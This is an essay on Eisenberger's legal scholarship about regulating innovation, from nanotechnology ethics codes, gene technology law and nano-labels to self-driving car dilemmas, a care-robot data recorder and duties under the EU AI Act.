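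The Commission did not define "ethically acceptable". Vöneky and von Achenbach could not tell when research would count as a "moral threat" to people, or whether the fundamental rights in the code were those of the EU or of the member states. They also objected to denying funds wherever a violation of ethical principles "would be possible", since hardly anyone can predict the later uses of basic research. Under the German text, researchers should be answerable to present and future generations for the social, ecological and health effects of their work. The two lawyers argued that German authorities would clearly breach the German constitution by implementing this, because the constitution permits such a duty only when the law confines it to protecting constitutional interests such as life and health. Eisenberger and Nentwich read the principle more mildly, because the word "accountability"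 in the English version does not suggest legal liability.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such questions to a funding agency or an ethics committee. Parliament cannot foresee every experiment, while a committee can study the actual protocol and change its view as knowledge grows. *The consolidation process of the EU regulatory framework on nanotechnologies* (Ruggiu 2015) describes the EU's early policy as adaptive, experimental and flexible, with the code as its high point. Open moral terms are also already familiar in law. Austrian courts have long struck down contracts that offend "good morals", and their published judgments have made the phrase fairly predictable. Ethics committees, however, mostly deliberate in private, so their decisions can hardly build comparable precedent.

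The Commission planned to review the code every two years and held a public consultation in early 2010, but member states resisted and the revision failed. According to Ruggiu, the political agreement behind the flexible approach broke down in 2009. The recommendation nevertheless remained formally in place, and EU Monitor lists its end date as 31 December 9999.

The argument from expertise works better for committees with a narrow task. Section 30 of the Universities Act (JUSLINE, *§ 30 UG Ethikkommission*) requires every Austrian university with a medical faculty to have an ethics committee, which assesses clinical trials, new medical methods and applied medical research on people. Novak (2018) writes in *Ethikkommissionen und Wissenschaftsfreiheit* that the committee's purpose is to protect patients. Doctors know a good deal about which trials endanger patients, and a court can check a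 decision against that purpose. A general instruction to keep research ethical has no comparable expertise behind it and gives a court no specific purpose to check against. A toxicologist, for example, can say whether a particle reaches the brain but has no special authority on whether it is wrong to enhance a healthy brain.

### Social compatibility and the state of the art

Social compatibility clauses make research or marketing depend on its effects on society. Under the nanotechnology code, for example, research funders should favour work of general benefit and carry out a cost-benefit analysis before awarding grants. Freedom of research is the main legal limit on these requirements, which put basic research at a disadvantage because its benefits are so hard to estimate in advance.

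Marketing clauses apply once there is a product. Section 63 of the Austrian Gene Technology Act of 1994 lets the federal government act by ordinance against genetically modified products that would burden society or a social group, if nothing can offset the burden and it seems unacceptable on economic, social or moral grounds. For example, a modified maize might be safe to eat and harmless to wildlife, but organic farms could lose their certification when its pollen drifts onto their land. The maize would pass an ordinary risk assessment, but under section 63 the farmers' losses could count against it.

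EU law leaves little room for this test. Once the EU has authorised a genetically modified product, a member state may normally keep it off the market only on new evidence of risks to health or the environment. Moral arguments have not helped much either. Poland defended a ban on modified seed partly on religious and ethical grounds, but lost before the Court of Justice in 2009 because it had not shown that these were its real reasons. In 2015 EU lawmakers allowed member states to restrict the cultivation of modified crops for reasons that include socio-economic effects. Austria can therefore ban cultivation of the imaginary maize on social grounds, but it cannot use the same rule to ban the sale of imported maize.

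The Gene Technology Act also contains a technology clause. Section 3 permits work with modified organisms only if the state of science and technology gives no reason to expect harm to safety. Lawyers distinguish several such standards, and the German Federal Constitutional Court explained the differences in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision on a nuclear reactor. The "generally recognised rules of technology" are what most practitioners already accept. The "state of the art" covers more advanced methods that work in practice but are not yet common. The "state of science and technology" requires whatever the latest research shows to be necessary, even if industry cannot yet do it.

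If three factories successfully use a new chimney filter and the rest of the industry does not, the recognised rules do not require it, but the state of the art may. In an Austrian permit procedure, an official expert normally gives an opinion on this. The authority must check whether the opinion is complete and logical, but its lawyers cannot redo the chemistry. A neighbour who disagrees usually needs to be able to afford another expert, because Austria's Administrative Court does not let a layperson defeat a sound expert opinion simply by asserting the opposite. In practice, the two experts may therefore settle the legal question of whether a factory must install the filter.

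Technology clauses can raise economic as well as technical questions, which may explain why Eisenberger treats them alongside social tests. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires the "best available techniques", and a technique counts as available only if the industry can use it under economically viable conditions. Two engineers might therefore agree on what a filter removes but disagree on whether the industry can afford it.

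If parliament wrote filter types into statutes, the law would soon require less protection than engineers could provide. The German court accepted open technology clauses in *Kalkar* partly for that reason. The procedure under the Industrial Emissions Directive is a compromise. National officials, industry and environmental groups work on the technical documents, and the Commission then adopts the conclusions that permit authorities must use. A public body therefore takes responsibility for the result, which does not happen when a statute refers to the state of the art.

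### Labels and the democracy principle

Eisenberger's last technique chapter moves from experts to the public. *On voluntary and obligatory nano-labelling*, a 2012 dossier she wrote with Sabine Greßler and Nentwich for the Institute of Technology Assessment, covers the labelling duties in more detail. The EU introduced these duties for cosmetics, food and biocides (such as disinfectants and insect sprays). Manufacturers must add "nano" in brackets after the ingredient, as in "titanium dioxide (nano)" on a sunscreen. Only biocide labels must also mention related risks. Attempts to require labels on electronic devices and novel foods had failed by 2012.

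The dossier treats buyers as participants in managing risk because they can refuse the product. In its German version, *Zur freiwilligen und verpflichtenden Nano-Kennzeichnung von verbrauchernahen Produkten*, Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich explain that lawmakers use information when they know too little to impose a ban or a command. Many consumers want this information. In a 2008 survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, 67% of respondents favoured clear labels on cosmetics made with nanotechnology. A later EU study, covered in CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Consumers ‘demand better labelling’ of nanomaterials, finds EU study* (2020), found that most consumers still wanted better labels on everyday products.

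It is less clear what buyers can do with the word "nano". According to Analytik News, experts at the EU's Joint Research Centre stressed that the presence of a nanomaterial does not automatically imply a risk. Manufacturers feared that shoppers would read a short label as a warning and ignore a long one. Eisenberger and her co-authors also raised the legal objection that the nano labelling duties treat similar products unequally and make it harder to see who is responsible for controlling risk. EU labels originally marked products with evident risks, whereas these duties cover a few product groups whether or not the material is dangerous or an authority has already assessed it.

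The dossier also casts doubt on the idea that labels raise acceptance. A label's effect depends on what people already think of the technology, so it can just as well reduce sales. The choice it offers is real because people can decide against the product. But only buyers have this choice, and the more they buy, the more influence they have. The label on a finished sunscreen gives no say to a worker who inhales the powder in the factory.

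Administrative law also has a "democracy principle" (the quotation marks are from Eisenberger's introduction), for example in section 3 of the Gene Technology Act. It requires authorities to inform the public and let people take part in carrying out the Act, but only as the Act's other provisions lay down. The principle therefore adds little to specific procedures such as public hearings on the release of genetically modified organisms. If a resident points out at a hearing that the test field floods every spring, the authority must consider it. But the authority cannot refuse a permit merely because 300 residents oppose genetic engineering if the applicant meets the statutory conditions, since Article 18 of the Federal Constitutional Law binds it to the statute. The quotation marks are fair, because the democratic decision in the constitutional sense was made earlier, when the elected parliament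 passed the statute.

There is good evidence that officials often want public acceptance more than the public's advice. The consultation paper for the nanotechnology code, *Towards a Code of Conduct for Responsible Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies Research*, describes public acceptance as a precondition for commercialising nanotechnology. Austrian policy-makers often saw participation as public relations and a way to gauge the public mood, according to a 2010 study summarised in the Institute of Technology Assessment's *The working papers of the ITA*. Austria's Nanoinformations-Kommission (2013), which advised the health minister on nanotechnology and society, centred its draft rules of procedure on communication and on reflecting the range of opinion.

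Citizens can also start a procedure themselves by petition. In 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetically modified food and the release of modified organisms, which obliged parliament to debate their demands but not to adopt them. The European citizens' initiative "One of Us" collected about 1.7 million signatures for an end to EU funding of research that destroys human embryos. The Commission had to give a reasoned answer, but in 2014 it declined to propose a law, and in 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that it was free to decline.

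## Her later work on AI and robots compared with the book

Much of what Eisenberger has written since the book concerns machines that act without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars, care robots and other AI systems. This work returns to the book's question of who may decide about values. She and the engineer Christian Joachim Gruber wrote a chapter on cars that learn to drive from data for *Autonomes Fahren und Recht* (2017), a volume on autonomous driving and law that she edited with the public lawyer Konrad Lachmayer and the attorney Georg Eisenberger. They write that, before it faces a fait accompli, a democratic society has to discuss how much power over life and death such cars may have, and they cite *Innovation im Recht* in a footnote at this point. In her other writing on these machines, the connection to the book has to be inferred from the content.

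### Cars that must choose whom to hit

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram whose driver can steer away from five workers, but only onto a track where one worker stands. Self-driving cars make this "trolley problem" a practical one. Suppose a car's brakes fail with three pedestrians ahead and one in the next lane. A human driver has a fraction of a second to react, and a court decides afterwards whether to excuse the result, whereas a manufacturer can decide years earlier how every car of that model will respond.

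In her chapter of the 2017 volume, Eisenberger tests possible rules against fundamental rights. The volume's introduction, *Einleitung*, by Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger, explains that she starts from the state's duty to protect life. The state may not allow algorithms that can decide over life and death onto the market without a legal framework, so it cannot leave the choice to manufacturers alone. Lachmayer argues in his chapter that purely private programming is a problem for democracy because the software steers how people behave. He suggests borrowing from environmental impact assessment to give the public a say. Under the reasoning about Article 18 of the Federal Constitutional Law in *Innovation im Recht*, parliament would presumably have to settle at least the main rule by statute.

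Eisenberger distinguishes rules based on the people involved, on a comparison of outcomes, and on a process such as chance. She rejects comparing outcomes because it requires weighing human lives against each other, which the law does not allow. Personal criteria such as status or wealth would regularly violate the principle of equality. But she thinks a self-driving car could, in certain conflicts, consider whether people obeyed the traffic rules, or choose at random.

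In the example, a rule that saves the greater number kills one person, while choosing at random with a fair coin kills two on average (half of three plus half of one). Someone who does not know which of the four pedestrians she will be has a one-in-four risk of death under the first rule and a one-in-two risk under the coin, so she has good reason to prefer the first. This is a serious objection to Eisenberger's answer of random choice. The best reply is that people do not share the risk equally. Under the first rule, someone who usually walks alone would be at a disadvantage against groups, and the state would have approved this in advance.

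Germany's position is slightly different. In 2017, its ethics commission on automated driving also refused to offset victims against each other, but considered it justifiable to program cars generally to reduce the number of people injured. Since 2021, the German Road Traffic Act has prohibited weighting lives by personal characteristics, but it does not expressly prohibit comparing the number of people at risk.

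A rule based on conduct has different problems. Protecting a pedestrian who crosses on green over one who crosses on red seems fair, but a four-year-old running after a ball also breaks the rules, and the car would have to recognise the difference almost instantly.

### Cars that learn from human drivers

In a conventionally programmed self-driving car, people write every rule, including how large a gap in cross traffic the car needs before it turns. Traffic law leaves many such details open. Gruber and Eisenberger point out that the programmers' values and the company's preference for sporty or cautious driving therefore end up in the code. With deep learning, engineers train a neural network on recordings of human driving. Much of the programmers' influence then passes to whoever sets the goals, selects the data and drives the training cars.

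A network trained this way also learns human drivers' bad habits, such as briefly crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Gruber and Eisenberger see some advantage in this, because such a car is easier to predict and traffic keeps moving. For rules that matter to safety, such as speed limits, they propose a conventionally programmed layer that can override the network.

Elsewhere in the volume, Eisenberger and Lachmayer each propose that manufacturers disclose their code to an inspection body. This would achieve little with a neural network, because an inspector could read its connections without understanding what they do. Gruber and Eisenberger therefore suggest a system closer to a driving licence. An authority would approve a car after a set number of accident-free test kilometres or scenarios, and would in principle repeat all the tests after every software update. They concede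 that tests can cover only part of real traffic. After a crash, investigators could often establish the circumstances but not why the car made its mistake, and legal concepts such as justification and responsibility would lose importance.

One can object that safety matters more than explanations. The volume's introduction reports estimates that autonomous cars could help reduce accidents by 90 to 94%. If a car that nobody can explain came near this, many people would die because it was kept off the road. Gruber and Eisenberger accept that learned algorithms will produce better cars, but they also expect that people will have to adapt to these cars. Pedestrians might have to wait until a car has stopped completely, or give a hand signal that it can decode. A legislature that required this would restrict pedestrians so that the cars could work. The book's argument about lawmakers who appeal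 to the nature of a technology applies here too, since such a rule would still be a political choice.

### A recorder for a care robot

Eisenberger has also helped to design a technical safeguard. In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (2023), Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, including Eisenberger, present a data recorder for GARMI, a humanoid service robot for healthcare. They derived four technical requirements for the recorder from interviews, fieldwork, and ethical and legal analysis.

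The recorder logs and displays interactions between the robot and people. In a rehabilitation exercise, for example, it can show the forces at work in a virtual environment, according to an interview published by MIRMI, the Munich robotics institute that develops GARMI. Its main purpose is to help find out what went wrong after an accident. The display also lets people without technical training take part in holding someone responsible. A patient who cannot interpret a table of forces may be able to follow an animation of the robot pushing her arm too far.

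In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a similar device, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores sensor data, motor data and control decisions. The Munich group avoids the name "black box" because it suggests something nobody can look into.

The group wants the recorder to help meet the EU's rules on both medical devices and data protection, which can conflict. An accident investigator would like complete data, stored for a long time. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires operators to collect no more data than they need, delete it when they no longer need it, and take special care with health data. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Robotics in nursing care*, the recorder shows interactions in anonymised form. But if a patient says that the robot hurt her shoulder, somebody must be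 able to link the recording to her, and data that allow this are not legally anonymous. The operator could separately store the key that links recordings to patients and use it only after an incident. It would still be unclear whether a patient with dementia can consent to the recording, and whether a nursing home may use it to check how fast its nurses work.

The recorder came out of a project in which lawyers, ethicists and social scientists worked alongside the engineers. In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* (2024), Breuer, Witz and colleagues, again including Eisenberger, look back on more than four years of this work. They emphasise peer relationships, which challenged the researchers' disciplinary identities but also helped them learn from one another. Because they are reflecting on their own project, their findings are weak evidence that this approach made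 GARMI a better robot than an outside ethics review would have.

The project revealed differences among the people who would have to work with such robots. Nursing students often hoped that robots would take over documentation. Nursing researchers wanted studies that compare robots with what human care can achieve under optimal conditions.

Embedded ethics has an advantage over the ethics clauses in the book because ethicists can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. But it has no legal force of its own. The engineers may ignore the advice, and a patient cannot ask a court to review it.

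### What the AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is binding law. In *Regulating AI* (2024), the English version of her article "KI regulieren: Tun wir das Richtige?" in the newspaper *Der Standard*, Eisenberger describes it as classical product safety law based on levels of risk. The Act bans some systems, such as one that uses only people's citizenship or place of residence to predict whether they will commit crimes. A care robot in a retirement home is allowed but must meet strict quality and security requirements. The finance ministry's chatbot only has to make clear that it is an AI.

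Eisenberger has written legal commentaries, which explain a law article by article, on several of the Act's central provisions. The University of Vienna's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger* includes her work on Articles 16 to 21, 26 and 27, and her work with Thomas Sebastian Binder on Articles 59, 60 and 62. According to the university, a second edition of the first group appeared in 2026. The part on Articles 26 and 27 grew from 29 to 54 pages.

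Articles 16 to 21 apply to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. A provider must run a quality management system, keep the technical documentation for ten years and store the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must have the system assessed for conformity before sale, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and give authorities the information they request. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and stop using it if it becomes dangerous. They must also tell people when the system makes or supports certain decisions about them.

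Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. For example, Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) planned a system to sort job seekers into groups with high, medium or low chances of finding work, and the group would influence what support they received. The model lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for women with care duties. The data protection authority stopped the project in 2020, before the AI Act existed, and years of litigation followed.

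If the AMS introduced such a system, Article 27 would first require it to describe where in its work it would use the score, for example when a counsellor chooses a training course. The AMS would then have to state how long and how often it intends to use the system, and which groups the system is likely to affect, including women with care duties and people with disabilities.

Next, the AMS must use the provider's information to set out the specific harm to these groups. If the provider reports that the system sorts 85% of people correctly, a service that scores 200,000 people a year would have to expect about 30,000 errors and find out whether they affect one group more than others. The AMS would also have to explain how its staff oversee the system. A counsellor with ten minutes per client may rarely overrule a score, even with full authority to. Finally, the AMS would set out what happens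 if harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The AMS would send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form and update the assessment when circumstances change. It could reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. The authority does not have to approve the result, and Article 27 sets no risk limit above which the AMS would have to abandon the system. The body that wants to use the system therefore makes the first judgement on whether its risks are acceptable. The Act's recitals suggest that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require this.

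Articles 59 and 60 deal with experiments. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines but remain liable for damage. Article 59 allows them to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest, such as health or the environment, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They may not use this processing to make decisions about the people whose data they reuse.

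Article 60 allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, extendable once. The people involved must usually consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. If the authority does not respond to a test plan within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. This favours innovators, since an overworked authority can approve an experiment without examining it.

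The AI Act also uses what the book calls "norms as an offer", with the same presumption of conformity for those who follow them. But most providers of the high-risk uses it lists may assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard, so not following one is less of a burden for them than for a toy manufacturer.

Standards for AI systems are harder to write than standards for physical products. A laboratory can measure how fast a flame spreads across a costume, but if an AI system wrongly places 8% of women and 5% of men in the lowest group, someone has to use more than statistics to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

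The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was a main reason for delaying the high-risk rules. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, when Articles 59 and 60 also began to apply. Articles 16 to 21, 26 and 27 were originally due to apply from the same date. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Member states also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up their sandboxes.

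### Whether the Act protects the people affected

AI regulation appears often in the University of Vienna's *List of Lectures and Organised Events*, which also includes her 2024 inaugural lecture, "Technologische Erosionen im Recht" ("Technological erosions in law"). These titles indicate only her subjects, but she sets out a position in *Regulating AI*. She asks why a sausage stand in Vienna must meet more requirements than a "socio-technological experiment worth billions". At the time, companies could release language models to millions of users without any external quality assessment. She also notes a reluctance to apply existing laws, such as data protection, copyright and competition law, and the common belief that law is too slow for new technology. She challenges much the same belief in the book's reply to Pauger, which she does not cite here.

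In her view, the Act regulates "too much and too little at the same time". It gives industry expensive and difficult tasks but does too little about AI in war and its effects on the climate. Her main criticism is that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights without giving individuals the means to enforce them. People may report violations and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision, but it is almost impossible for them to take legal action over a breach. The Act also doesn't provide for citizens to participate. Protection depends mainly on industry and the public bodies that use AI, which is the kind of shift in decision-making power that the book examines.

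Defenders of the Act can answer that it was meant to work alongside other laws. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation and restricts fully automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, and Austria's Administrative Court applied this reasoning to the AMS system later that month. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Consumer associations can also bring collective actions against businesses that break the AI Act. Product safety law also acts before anyone is hurt, and it protects people who would never discover the error or could not afford a lawyer. As for AI in war, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

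This reply is strong for someone injured by a defective robot or rejected by a bank, but weaker for an unemployed woman whom the AMS places in the wrong group. She has no physical injury, and she is not a consumer of the AMS. The choice of a training course is usually not a formal decision that she could appeal. She could invoke data protection or equality law, but she would first have to discover that the score had influenced her counsellor. The Act's duty to inform her would help with that, once it applies. Eisenberger still prefers having the Act to having none, and she thinks it is much better than its reputation. She argues that people who want to keep their freedoms have to accept that democracy and the rule of law cost money and take time.
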